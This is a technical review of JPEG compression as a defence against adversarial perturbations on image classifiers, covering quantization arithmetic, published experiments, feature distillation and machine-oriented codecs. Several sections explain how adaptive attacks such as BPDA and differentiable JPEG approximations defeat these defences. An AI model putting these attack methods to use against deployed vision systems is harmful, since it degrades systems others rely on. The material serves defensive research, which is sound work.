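Two observers agree on an image when both get it right or both get it wrong. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of images even if their mistakes are unrelated, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a κ of 0.5. People's errors resembled each other much more than they resembled the models' errors. Most models made similar mistakes, even when their training methods were quite different. More training data brought the models closer to people on some image sets but not all.

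A network can thus match human accuracy even though its recognition channel differs from a person's. Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 networks, many of them from this benchmark, including vision transformers and networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. All 76 had a wider channel than the average person.

The choice of test images can bias such comparisons. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses experiments on the smallest crop of a photograph that an observer can still recognise. When people's responses determined the crops, cutting them slightly further reduced people's accuracy by 71 percentage points and that of machine vision algorithms by only 14. When a machine's responses determined the crops, the machine's accuracy fell more than people's. The first result, which seemed to show that people rely on precise details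 in a way that machines do not, therefore depended on how the crops were chosen. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this bias by applying the same set of distortions to the images for both people and machines.

Adversarially trained networks went against the general trend. Geirhos and colleagues tested five of them and found that stronger adversarial training made the networks more vulnerable to random degradations. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Stronger training also brought their shape bias closer to the human level, beyond that of nearly all the other models. Adversarial training therefore makes a network more like people in its use of shape but less like them in its handling of ordinary distortions and, on Subramanian and colleagues' measurements, in the width of its recognition channel.

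## Why does JPEG leave adversarial perturbations in place?

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) argues for JPEG as a defence because adversarial noise is often "indiscernible by the human eye" and JPEG selectively drops information that people do not notice. On this reasoning, JPEG should remove the adversarial perturbation too. The defence would also be easy to deploy, because most operating systems can already read and write JPEG files, and the defender does not need to retrain the classifier or know which attack to expect.

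The argument also tacitly assumes that compression causes few errors of its own and that attackers will not change their methods once they know about the JPEG step.

### A budget is not a visibility threshold

Researchers often describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, but few measure whether anyone can see them. Most limit the size of the change instead. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that the distance between the original and altered images should ideally be perceptual, but that most researchers use a simple distance between pixel values. One such distance is the largest change to any pixel value, which the perturbation budget ε limits. Another is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Neither depends on spatial frequency or on what the picture shows, so the same budget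 allows both fine grain in gravel and a broad smudge across a clear sky.

Some published adversarial perturbations are plainly visible. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017), Shin and Song note that people can sometimes see unnatural fine detail or dot patterns in attacked images. Contrary to usual practice, *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) sets a separate limit on the perturbation at each DCT frequency, based on estimates of the just noticeable difference.

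### Three changes of four grey levels

JPEG does not check whether a particular change is visible, because the encoder receives only the altered picture and has no original to compare it with. It rounds every coefficient to a multiple of that coefficient's quantization step.

Take a flat mid-grey block, for which all 64 brightness coefficients are zero, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255. At quality 50, as in the earlier example, an even brightening of 4 levels survives intact and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard of the same strength disappears. The attacker could also brighten the left half by 4 levels and darken the right half by 4. This mostly affects the slowest horizontal pattern. The absolute values of its cosine over the eight columns add up to 5.126, which gives

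F(1,0) = ¼ · (1/√2) · 8 · 4 · 5.126 ≈ 29.0

The quantisation step is 11, so the encoder rounds the coefficient from 2.6 steps to 3, and the decoder restores it as 33. One smaller coefficient, F(3,0), also remains nonzero after rounding. In the decoded block, the left half is about 3 to 6 levels brighter than the original grey, and the right half is darker by the same amounts.

The table compares the three changes at quality 50 and at the default quality of 75.

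| Change | Largest coefficient | Step at quality 50 | Decoded | Step at quality 75 | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block brighter | 32.0 | 16 | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Left half brighter, right half darker | 29.0 | 11 | 33 | 6 | 30 |
| Checkerboard | 26.3 | 99 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Even the checkerboard partly survives at quality 75. Its main coefficient is just over half a quantisation step, so the encoder rounds it up to a full step and the decoder restores it at nearly twice its original size. The decoded checkerboard changes pixels by about 12 levels either way in the middle of the block, three times the attacker's change, but almost disappears in the corners. Compression would have completely removed a checkerboard of 3 levels.

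JPEG can also preserve broad colour changes. If the attacker raises blue by 4 levels and lowers red and green by 4 across a wide area, the Cb channel rises by 4. Its average coefficient is then 32, which the decoder returns as 34 because the quantisation step is 17. A pixel-by-pixel checkerboard of the same colours disappears from Cb before the DCT, when the encoder averages neighbouring pixels.

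The changes that survive at quality 50 are the broad ones, which people see best. The standard's example table came from measured visibility thresholds, and a change of two whole steps in F(0,0) is large by that table. JPEG keeps this change because it counts as visible under JPEG's model of the eye, even though it is within the attacker's budget. A viewer may still miss it in a photograph, where other detail can mask it and there is no original for comparison.

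### Rounding in a photograph

Many coefficients in photographs are nonzero to begin with, and JPEG can also preserve changes to these that are far too small to see. In Wallace's example block, the coefficient for average brightness was 235.6, which the encoder rounded to 15 steps of 16, or 240. If an attacker lowers it by 4, which darkens the block by half a grey level, the new value is 231.6, or 14.475 steps. The encoder rounds this to 14 steps and the decoder returns 224, so JPEG has turned a change of 4 into a change of 16.

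Most coefficients are not so close to a rounding boundary. If the original value is equally likely to be anywhere between two multiples of the step s, a change of size p (smaller than s) pushes it across a boundary with probability p/s. When it does, the decoded value changes by s. The average change is therefore

(p/s) · s = p

which is exactly what the attacker put in. Rounding makes the perturbation noisier but does not shrink it on average. The attacker's combined push on the loss therefore survives on average, while the added noise partly cancels across blocks.

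JPEG reliably removes a small change only where the original coefficient is close to zero compared with the quantisation step. In smooth parts of a photograph, most coefficients are this small, especially at high frequencies. In Wallace's block, 58 of the 64 rounded to zero. Fewer coefficients are this small at the lowest frequencies or in strongly textured areas. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) also note in *Feature Distillation* that rounding a perturbed coefficient can cause a larger error than the perturbation itself.

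### The first experiments

The first dedicated study of JPEG as a defence, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016), started instead from the observation that nearly all image collections consist of JPEG files. A classifier therefore learns only from images that JPEG can produce, and an attacker's change probably takes an image outside that set. Compressing the changed image again might bring it back into the set.

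One experiment used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to attack OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, with three different limits on perturbation size, and then compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75. OverFeat's accuracy on the unattacked images was 58%.

| Budget | Accuracy after attack | After attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

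JPEG compression reversed most of the damage from the smallest perturbations but little of the damage from larger ones. Dziugaite and colleagues considered even the largest perturbations barely visible to an untrained eye, and concluded that compression was far from a solution.

They also tested whether any disturbance of similar strength would have helped. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. At the smallest budget, accuracy fell from 23% without treatment to 7%. The benefit therefore depended on where JPEG made its changes.

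Dziugaite and colleagues said they did not yet understand why JPEG reversed the small perturbations. The idea about JPEG training images does not fully explain it, because they had rescaled and cropped the photographs before the attack, so the blocks of the original files no longer matched those of the new compression. Rounding is a simpler explanation. If a perturbation's signs vary from pixel to pixel without a pattern, each DCT coefficient typically changes by about ε. At quality 75, JPEG rounds the brightness coefficients in steps of 5 to 61, depending on frequency. A change of 1 will rarely move a coefficient away from zero, while a change of 10 often will at the lowest frequencies.

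Das and colleagues reported much better results. They tested two attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, on small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, even compression at quality 100 made DeepFool much less successful. Every quantization step is 1 at that quality, so Das and colleagues suspected that DeepFool relied heavily on colour, which JPEG stores at reduced resolution at every quality setting.

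They then retrained each classifier on compressed images, once at each of nine qualities from 100 to 20. Each of the nine resulting classifiers labelled every test image at all nine qualities, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the category.

| | Original classifier | 81 votes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM (about 5 levels) | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
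| Traffic signs, no attack | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM (about 20 levels) | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

These figures are for perturbations that Das and colleagues computed on the original classifier, without compression. Nobody attacked the whole voting system. Das and colleagues suggested that the defender could switch to another combination of JPEG qualities if an attacker learned of the scheme. However, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied defences that combined several weaker ones and found that the combinations were not strong.

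The benefit of JPEG also varies widely with the attack. Liu and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet photographs that MobileNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly, then compressed them at quality 90. Compression raised accuracy from 10% to 68% against an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that minimises the Euclidean distance from the original image, but only from 0% to 5% against FGSM. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier errs leaves the image only just misclassified, so a slight disturbance can undo it. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that JPEG2000, a later codec that doesn't use the 8 by 8 DCT, protects better than JPEG against FGSM and its many-step version.

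Heavier compression removes more of the perturbation but also more of the information the classifier needs. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes this trade-off as a major limitation of compression defences. Das and colleagues saw it on CIFAR-10. As they lowered the JPEG quality, attacks succeeded less often at first and then more often, probably because compression errors had begun to cause misclassifications.

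### Which frequencies perturbations occupy

Liu and colleagues trained a MobileNet on ImageNet photographs saved at quality 100 and tested it on clean and FGSM-attacked images at qualities 100, 90, 75 and 50. Quality 50 gave the best protection, but the attack still succeeded 62% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 8%. They also measured the change in each of the 64 DCT coefficients and found that the perturbations were spread almost randomly across them. A quantization table with large steps at high frequencies and small steps at low frequencies leaves much of such a perturbation in place.

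This even spread arises partly because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that taking the sign turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content.

To see which frequencies the classifier is sensitive to, one study converted gradients to DCT coefficients before taking signs, and averaged them over many images. With ResNet-18 classifiers, the gradients were strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and its smaller-picture version, TinyImageNet. The pattern stayed the same with another architecture, with an attack limited by Euclidean distance, and after shrinking the ImageNet pictures, so image size alone does not explain the difference between data sets.

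Maiya and colleagues also ran attacks limited to one frequency at a time. At each step they erased all but one of the gradient's DCT coefficients and used the result to update the image. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did the most damage to ordinarily trained classifiers. They also trained classifiers on images missing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, then tested them on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. A defence that works on CIFAR-10 by removing high frequencies may therefore do much less for ordinary photographs.

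They call it a fallacy to infer that perturbations must have high frequencies because they are invisible, and add that early successes with blurring and JPEG reinforced this belief. They write that most of those experiments used only CIFAR-10. In the first JPEG study, however, Dziugaite and colleagues used ImageNet and still recovered most of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation size.

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites studies in which high frequencies dominate universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a classifier on many different images. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), by contrast, limits the attacker's search to low frequencies, because JPEG's success suggests that they contain most of a picture's important content. In its tests, adversarial images seemed to be most common when the search used only the lowest eighth of frequencies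 in each direction.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) offers a way to reconcile these findings: the spectrum of a perturbation depends on the data set and on the frequencies the classifier has learned to use. When a classifier relied more on low frequencies, perturbations against it also shifted towards low frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) notes that attacks can become stronger by using both ends of the spectrum. A defender therefore cannot make a classifier safe by deleting one frequency band.

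An attacker who also wants the changes to be hard to see often does best by altering middle frequencies. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, Sielmann (2023) altered DCT coefficients directly and compared each attack's success with how different the image looked, as estimated by programs. Middle frequencies often gave the most success for a given estimated difference, and their advantage was clearest when the defender used JPEG. *Adversarial perturbations straight on JPEG coefficients* (Sielmann and Stelldinger, 2024) contains part of this work. The result is consistent with the eye being most sensitive to low frequencies and JPEG's quantization table rounding high ones most coarsely. However, people might rank the images differently from the programs.

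### Attackers who expect JPEG

In all the defence experiments described so far, the attacker ignored JPEG. Guo and colleagues call this a gray-box setting, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. An adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the defence. JPEG seemed to make such attacks difficult because rounding interferes with the gradient.

To attack the whole system, an attacker needs to know how the loss changes when a pixel of the uncompressed image changes. By the chain rule, that rate is a product that includes the derivative of the rounding step. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The product is therefore zero almost everywhere, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow.

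Guo and colleagues wrote that an ideal defence would be non-differentiable and possibly random. *Shield* (2018), a successor to the voting system of Das and colleagues, has both properties. It compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. But harmful changes can still exist where the gradient is zero. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence seems robust because it hides the gradients an attack needs.

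Shin and Song got around the problem by replacing rounding with a similar function that has a useful slope:

round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For x = 2.3 this gives 2.027 instead of 2, with a slope of 0.27 instead of zero, and the result is never more than 0.125 from true rounding. The encoder's other lossy step, averaging the colour channels, is linear and needs no replacement, and neither do the colour conversion and the DCT. An attacker can therefore compute a gradient through this approximation of JPEG, use it to build the perturbation, and then submit the image to a system that uses real JPEG.

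The test used a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the attacker takes ten steps within a budget of 3/255. Each column corresponds to a different treatment of the image before classification.

| Perturbation computed | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Without JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
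| Through JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| For all four treatments at once | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

With JPEG compression at quality 50, the classifier's accuracy is 30.4% against an attacker who ignores the compression and 0.6% against one who plans for that quality. An attacker who does not know the quality can combine the gradients for all four treatments, giving more weight to those where the attack is less successful, and do well against each.

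A perturbation made for one JPEG quality can still work at another. Shin and Song's perturbation for quality 50 cut accuracy to 6.5% at quality 75, but it failed at quality 25, where it did no more damage than one computed without JPEG. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) recommends low frequencies because it argues that a perturbation made for quality 50 will fail at quality 75, which is too strong as a general rule given Shin and Song's result.

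Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing just any error. With perturbations limited to 7/255 and JPEG quality set to 25, those computed without JPEG produced the chosen category in 0.1% of cases, and those computed for all four treatments did so in 69.1%. Shin and Song present this as a 691-fold improvement, but the 0.1% baseline is one success in 1,000 photographs.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that an attacker does not even need a good imitation of JPEG. A decompressed picture looks much like the original, so they treated the codec as if it returned its input unchanged, but only when computing the gradient. If g is the codec and L the classifier's loss, the approximation is

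gradient of L(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of L(z) at z = g(x)

The attacker compresses the current image with real JPEG, runs the classifier on the result and computes the gradient with respect to the compressed pixels. The attacker then moves the uncompressed pixels in that direction and repeats. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough to work over many steps. This is called the straight-through approximation. It is a special case of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which also allows other substitutes for the missing derivative.

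Athalye and colleagues applied a new attack to the defences that Guo and colleagues had tested, including JPEG. The strongest of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy in the earlier tests, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the new attack, with perturbations whose Euclidean size was 1% of the image's. For defences that involve randomness, such as image cropping, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws.

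JPEG was one of many defences that relied on masked gradients. Of nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018, seven did so, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly. Their warning signs that a defence is masking gradients include a single-step attack working better than a many-step one, and a black-box attack beating one with full access to the model. Another is that some images resist an attack that can change them without limit, which should always succeed because the attacker could replace the whole picture.

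Differentiable versions of JPEG also help people protect their own photographs. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) perturbs portraits so that others cannot use them to train a deepfake generator. The protection has to survive compression when someone shares the picture, so the method applies the straight-through approximation to JPEG's rounding, which moves the perturbation towards the low and middle frequencies that JPEG preserves.

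### How much adaptation explains

In Shin and Song's experiments, JPEG compression at quality 50 alone lowers accuracy from 70.7% to 64.7%. A perturbation computed without JPEG lowers it by another 34 points, to 30.4%. The attacker did not adapt to JPEG, so this further loss occurs because JPEG preserves changes that affect the classifier, even though it was designed to keep what matters to the eye. An attacker who plans for JPEG removes nearly all of the remaining 30 points.

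How much an attacker gains by adapting to JPEG depends on the JPEG quality and the perturbation budget. At quality 75 the gain is small, because a perturbation computed without JPEG already reduces accuracy to 9.5%. At quality 25 adaptation accounts for most of the loss in accuracy. An attack that ignores JPEG lowers accuracy by 16 points, and one that plans for all four treatments lowers it by another 34. With a larger budget of 9/255, a single FGSM step that ignores JPEG reduces accuracy at quality 25 to 16.9%.

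Gradient masking is unrelated to human vision. Reducing the number of grey levels in an image also involves rounding, but it uses no frequency table or model of the eye. Liu and colleagues found that this defence had 0% accuracy against BPDA, the same as JPEG at quality 75. A codec based on a better model of the eye would still be open to an adaptive attack if the classifier remained sensitive to small changes in the details the codec keeps.

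Very strong compression still gives some protection. In the same test, JPEG kept 34% accuracy at quality 20 and 45% at quality 10. Some of this may be due to the attack, which treats JPEG as if it changed nothing. That is a poor approximation when the steps are so large, and a better attack might lower both numbers. Compression this strong also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 78% without JPEG to 68% at quality 20 and 61% at quality 10. Liu and colleagues attribute this loss to the shape of the standard table. To remove a large change at the lowest frequency, the encoder must also scale up every other step, which destroys high-frequency detail that the classifier uses. They therefore designed a new table around the classifier.

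## Can compression be redesigned for the classifier instead of the eye?

Liu and colleagues' redesigned JPEG, called "feature distillation", keeps JPEG's blocks, cosine patterns and rounding but replaces the quantization table. The classifier needs no retraining. The new quantization steps have to be large enough to erase a perturbation but small enough to keep the details the classifier uses, and most of the design is meant to balance these conflicting demands.

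### How large a step has to be

Let the budget ε be in grey levels, so that 4/255 means ε = 4. A DCT coefficient is a sum of the block's pixel values weighted by a cosine pattern, and in JPEG's scaling the squares of the 64 weights add up to 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a coefficient therefore cannot change by more than the Euclidean size of the change to the block:

|change in coefficient| ≤ √(64 · ε²) = 8ε

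Brightening the whole block evenly reaches this limit, and other patterns fall a little short of it. Since rounding removes anything smaller than half a step, a step s erases every change within the budget if s/2 > 8ε, which gives the rule

s > 16ε

The quantisation step has to exceed 64 in all 64 frequency bands at a budget of 4/255, and 128 at 8/255. A step of 64 in F(0,0) rounds the average brightness of each block to a multiple of 8 grey levels, and a step of 128 rounds it to a multiple of 16, so a smooth sky breaks up into squares. With the standard table, the brightness steps all exceed 64 only at quality 7 or below.

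### One pass or two

The rule assumes that the coefficient was zero before the attack, and it can fail otherwise. Suppose the step is 64 and the coefficient is 30, which rounds to 0. If the attacker adds 4, the new value of 34 rounds to 64, so compression has turned a change of 4 into a change of 64. The same rounding error weakens ordinary JPEG. Where coefficients vary widely, larger steps do not reduce the average change.

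Liu and colleagues' solution is to compress the image twice with the same step sizes. The camera compresses the raw image before an attacker can touch it, which leaves every coefficient at an exact multiple of its step size. In the example, the camera stores 0 instead of 30. The attacker then adds 4, and a second compression just before classification rounds the coefficient back to 0.

If every step exceeds 16ε, with a small margin for the rounding of pixel values between the passes, the classifier receives the same image with or without the attack, whatever the attacker knows. Few defences based on compression offer such a guarantee, but it has strict conditions. The defender must control the camera, and nobody may resize or crop the picture between the passes, because the 8 by 8 blocks must line up in both. The attack must also happen after the camera's pass. Liu and colleagues mention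 misread road signs as a danger, but an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign changes the scene before the camera records it, so the camera's pass rounds the perturbation together with the picture, as in the one-pass version.

### Finer steps for the strongest bands

Using one large step everywhere would lower clean accuracy too much. When Liu and colleagues raised the step in the one-pass version, accuracy on attacked images rose and clean accuracy fell, with the two curves crossing at a step between 20 and 40. They chose a step of 20 for the 15 bands with the most energy and 30 for the other 49, measuring a band's energy by the standard deviation of its coefficient across ordinary images. The strongest bands in photographs are mostly low frequencies, so the steps generally increase with frequency, as they do in JPEG's table, but vary much less. JPEG's brightness steps at quality 50 range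 from 10 to 121.

These steps are smaller than the rule requires. A step of 20 guarantees removal only for budgets below 1.25 grey levels, and a step of 30 only for budgets below about 1.9. The FGSM attack that Liu and colleagues used to tune the table had a budget of 0.008, or about 2 levels, which requires steps of 33. The table can still work well against FGSM because that attack spreads its changes over many frequencies and rarely moves any one coefficient close to the 8ε limit. An attacker who knew the table could concentrate the changes in the 15 bands with the smaller step.

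Zhang and Gao, in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, reuse the 16ε rule but choose the bands differently. For each band, they divide the spread of the perturbation's coefficients by that of the image's. Bands where the image dominates get a step of 16, which matches a budget of about one grey level, and the rest get 50. They compress red, green and blue directly because converting to JPEG's brightness and colour channels first made their classifier less accurate. They then retrain the classifier on compressed images with added noise.

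### Does energy measure sensitivity?

Liu and colleagues justify the finer steps with a short calculation. They write a pixel xₖ as a sum of cosine patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient:

xₖ = Σ cᵢⱼ · bᵢⱼ(k)

Here cᵢⱼ is the coefficient for one frequency and bᵢⱼ(k) is the value of that pattern at pixel k. They then differentiate the network's output N with respect to the pattern:

∂N/∂bᵢⱼ = ∂N/∂xₖ · cᵢⱼ

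The result grows with the coefficient, so they conclude that large coefficients matter most to the network and should get small steps. But compression never changes the cosine patterns, which are fixed. It changes the coefficients, so the relevant derivative is

∂N/∂cᵢⱼ = Σₖ ∂N/∂xₖ · bᵢⱼ(k)

This derivative is the pixel gradient projected onto the pattern. The size of the coefficient doesn't appear in it, so a network can be very sensitive to a frequency that is almost absent from the image. *JPEG Compliant Compression for Both Human and Machine, A Report* (Ye, 2025) defines the sensitivity of a band as the sum, over all blocks, of the squared derivative of the loss with respect to that band's coefficient.

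Choosing bands by energy can still help protect accuracy on clean images. Suppose the rounding step is 30 and the network is equally sensitive to two bands. If a band's coefficients typically reach 200, the rounding errors are spread evenly between −15 and 15, with a typical size of about 9. If they reach only 3, nearly all of them round to zero and the typical error is about 3. Finer steps therefore prevent more damage in the high-energy band. This gives no reason to expect an attacker to use the low-energy bands, because the attacker follows the derivative.

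### Results against unaware and adaptive attackers

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment on the same 100 correctly classified photographs as the MobileNet test described earlier, using six attacks designed without regard to the defence. They measured clean accuracy separately on 1,000 photographs, so accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy in the table. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from small patches of other images, and total variation minimisation drops some of a picture's pixels and then smooths it.

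| Defence | Average accuracy under six attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| Image quilting | 50.5% | 63.5% |
| Total variation minimisation | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| Feature distillation, one pass | 56% | 68.5% |
| Feature distillation, two passes | 91% | 68.5% |

JPEG at quality 90 is a weak baseline, because its brightness steps run from only 2 to 24. Liu and colleagues chose that quality to keep the loss of clean accuracy within 1%, the same limit they set for their own method. The one-pass results also varied widely around their average, from 86% against Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack to 13% against FGSM. Feature distillation took about 0.16 seconds per image, while quilting and total variation minimisation each took more than 30.

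For the adaptive test, Liu and colleagues ran BPDA on an Inception v3 classifier for 100 steps, and also for 200 and 300. They tested only the one-pass version.

| Compression | Accuracy under adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 0% | 74% |
| JPEG at quality 20 | 34% | 68% |
| JPEG at quality 10 | 45% | 61% |
| Feature distillation, steps 20 and 30 | 10% | 77% |
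| Feature distillation, steps 40 and 60 | 42% | 76% |
| Feature distillation, steps 60 and 90 | 60% | 74% |

The paper's abstract reports about 60% accuracy under this attack and a loss of about 1% in clean accuracy, but the two figures come from different settings. The setting that reaches 60% lowers clean accuracy by four points. When the loss is limited to one point, accuracy under attack is 10%.

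Even so, the flatter table, designed for the classifier, performs much better than JPEG's, which was designed for the eye. At quality 10, JPEG's brightness steps start at 50, and most of the high-frequency ones reach the cap of 255. Feature distillation with steps of 60 and 90 is slightly coarser at the low end and far finer at the high end. It keeps 13 points more clean accuracy and scores 15 points higher under attack.

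It is less certain that this compression provides security. The paper gives no perturbation budget for the adaptive test. As with JPEG at its lowest qualities, the large steps also make BPDA's approximation poor, so a better attack might leave less than 60%.

### Later re-evaluations

Other researchers have since tested feature distillation, mostly as a baseline for their own defences. Zeng, Qiu and colleagues (2020) rebuilt it for *A Data Augmentation-based Defense Method Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks* and attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with BPDA. After 50 rounds, the classifier was still right on about 40% of them with feature distillation, while its accuracy with three other defences had fallen below 5%. The attack aimed for a particular wrong category, which is harder than causing just any error.

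Their version may also have been coarser than the original. Zeng and colleagues measured a typical pixel change of 32 grey levels, much more than steps of 20 and 30 would normally cause. A change that large would make BPDA's approximation less accurate and make the defence look stronger than it is.

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) reports the same 40% and explicitly treats concealing gradients as a strength of feature distillation. It combines the codec with random distortions of the image. It also tests the pair against an attack that ignores the codec when computing perturbations and repeats until one succeeds. Accuracy fell to 40% after 50 rounds and to 8% after 10,000, which took about 20 hours. The codec only made harmful perturbations slow to find.

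The most damaging results come from Shukla, Turaga and Anand (2020). In *GraCIAS*, they ran Liu and colleagues' own code on ImageNet with its default settings and attacked it with 40 steps of BPDA and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Classifier | JPEG at quality 75 | Feature distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 9.82% | 13.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 0.35% |
| MobileNet | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 18.38% |

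Even these figures may be too high. In another of Shukla and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, a 40-step attack that ignored the codec left only 3.52%, so their adaptive attack was probably weaker than it could have been. But the budget is large enough that the 16ε rule would require quantization steps above 256, and the JPEG tables described earlier stop at 255, so the theory predicts failure at this budget.

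Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, avoided the gradient problem. Their attacker sends training images to the defended classifier, trains a substitute on its outputs and computes perturbations on the substitute. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, feature distillation generally did worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10 it was about the same or worse, apart from a gain of 13.8 points when the attacker had all the training data. Liu and colleagues had reported 81% for one pass and 99% for two in their black-box test, but Mahmood and colleagues point out that the attacker in that test could not query the defended system.

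These results are not directly comparable because the attacks differ in their budgets, images and goals. None of them supports relying on the one-pass version against an attacker who can adapt.

### Compressing the background harder

In *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) varied the compression by location in the image instead of by frequency. They had noticed that attacks alter the background as well as the object. Their encoder uses a second neural network to estimate where objects are, compresses the blocks outside them more heavily, and produces a file that any JPEG decoder can open.

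An attack can also mislead the second network by making areas that suggest the wrong category look important. Prakash and colleagues therefore add small random disturbances to the image and to the network's internal activity, then average the resulting maps. On 300 attacked ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 52% with ordinary JPEG at its best setting, 65% with a single map and 82% with averaged maps. The attacks in these tests were designed without considering the encoder. An attacker who considered it could put the perturbation on the object itself, where the encoder keeps the most detail.

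### Codecs that save bits for machines

Much of the work on compression for classifiers aims to make uploads smaller rather than to stop attacks. Sending a picture from a camera to a server can take more time and energy than classifying it there. If no person will look at the picture, there is little reason to use bits on detail that matters only to human viewers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepN-JPEG*, designed a compression table for classifiers, and several of them also worked on feature distillation. They first showed that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, lost about 9 points of accuracy when its test images were compressed at quality 20 instead of 100. In one example, removing an image's six highest frequencies changed the classifier's answer from "junco" to "robin", although a person could hardly see a difference. The classifier had given "junco" a probability of only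 19% before the change.

DeepN-JPEG measures the standard deviation of each of the 64 coefficients over a sample of images and uses a simple formula to convert it into a quantisation step. In the version for ImageNet, a coefficient with a deviation of 10 gets a step of about 157, one with a deviation of 40 gets a step of 40, and those with deviations above about 78 get the minimum step of 5. The files were about 3.5 times smaller than JPEG files at quality 100, with about the same accuracy on AlexNet and four other networks. Quality 100 is an easy baseline to beat, since most JPEG files are much smaller than that. The experiments did not include attacks on the classifiers.

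The paper justifies its steps with the same derivative that feature distillation uses, but Ye objects that the resulting table lacks theoretical support. *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks* (2020) adds that the formula allows only a narrow range of tables and that the formula's designers both tuned and tested it on ImageNet.

Later methods measure the classifier's sensitivity directly. According to *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026), the GRACE system computes the gradient of the loss for each frequency and colour channel, then uses it to choose both the quantization table and the colour conversion. Other researchers train the JPEG encoder's settings by gradient descent. This is difficult because it requires smooth formulas for both the file size and the rounding.

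Ye's method serves people and machines at once. The encoder minimises a weighted sum of squared errors,

Σ (1 + λSᵢ) · (error in coefficient i)²

in which Sᵢ is the sensitivity of band i, estimated from 10,000 images, and λ sets how much the machine counts. The human side is only a plain squared error, with no model of the eye. Ye reports files up to 9.6 times smaller than default JPEG with no loss of accuracy on AlexNet. With λ set to zero, accuracy was in most cases worse than with default JPEG at the same file size, so the gain came from the sensitivity term.

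Standards bodies are also developing compression for computer vision. MPEG, the committee behind many video formats, has projects to compress video for machine use and to compress the features that neural networks extract from video. JPEG AI, a codec built from neural networks, is meant to serve both human viewers and computer vision.

### Why a codec for machines is not a defence

The "just noticeable difference", which guided the design of JPEG's example tables, now has versions for machines, but their definitions serve different goals. *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision* (2021) built a first model of such a threshold. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) calls a change to a network's features imperceptible to the machine if the output for the task stays within a set tolerance. An engineer can then round the features more coarsely wherever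 the tolerance allows. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) instead defines the difference as the change at which a gradually distorted image first gets a wrong label, which makes it an adversarial perturbation.

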